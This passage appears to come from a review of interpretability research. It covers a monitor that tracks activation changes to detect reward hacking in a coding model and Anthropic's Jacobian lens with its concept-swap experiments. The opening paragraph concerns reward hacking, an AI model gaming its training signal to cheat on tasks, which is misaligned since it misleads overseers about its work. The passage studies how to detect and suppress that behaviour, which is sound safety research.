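The passages show what the direction responds to, but not whether it contributes to the cheating. This may not matter for monitoring, as long as the signal still accompanies the behaviour after training changes the model. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) tested whether it does, using a more elaborate monitor that follows how a model's activations change over time. Qu prepared the monitor on an early checkpoint of a coding model, without examples of hacking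 from the model itself. The unchanged monitor still detected hacking after reinforcement learning had made hacking more common. Steering with the same representation suppressed hacking while keeping successful honest answers, which is evidence that the behaviour depends on something the representation captures.

### Reading words with the J-lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, needs no labelled examples. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced in July, derives a direction for every token in the vocabulary from the model's own later layers. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation in layer $\ell$ at token $t$. The method calculates how a small change to it would affect the last layer at the same token and later ones, and averages over about 1,000 texts:

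$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

To read an activation, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$, then applies the model's final normalization and the unembedding $U$. This gives each token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Each row of $UJ_\ell$ is the direction for one token. Because these directions come from effects on the output, they are less likely than fitted probes to pick up patterns that the model does not use.

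For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged, which changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated intermediate step, such swaps made the answer that matched the swapped-in concept the model's first choice in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

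Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs. If the direction for "ant" contained some of the direction for "6", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers also split ordinary concept vectors in two. They computed each vector as the average activation for prompts that imply one intermediate concept, minus the average over all such concepts. The part they could build from up to 25 J-lens directions accounted for only 10–15% of the vector's variance. They then swapped each part separately in 90 questions:

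| What they swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The two words' J-lens directions | 60% |
| The J-lens part of the concept vector | 61% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-lens part held fixed | 6% |

Most of the vector therefore had little effect on these answers, and the J-lens part produced most of the vector's effect. A difference of averages can correctly identify a concept even if it consists mainly of components that the model doesn't use for the task.

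The J-lens can name only concepts that correspond to single tokens. Its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network, and some make no sense in later layers. Swaps were also less reliable across a broader set of questions. When the researchers replaced countries, months, animals and numbers in 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or language, the right answer for the replacement ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens direction.

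The same readable concept can affect a model's output on one task and not on another. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, among other languages, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, so the read-out alone could not have shown which answers depended on it.
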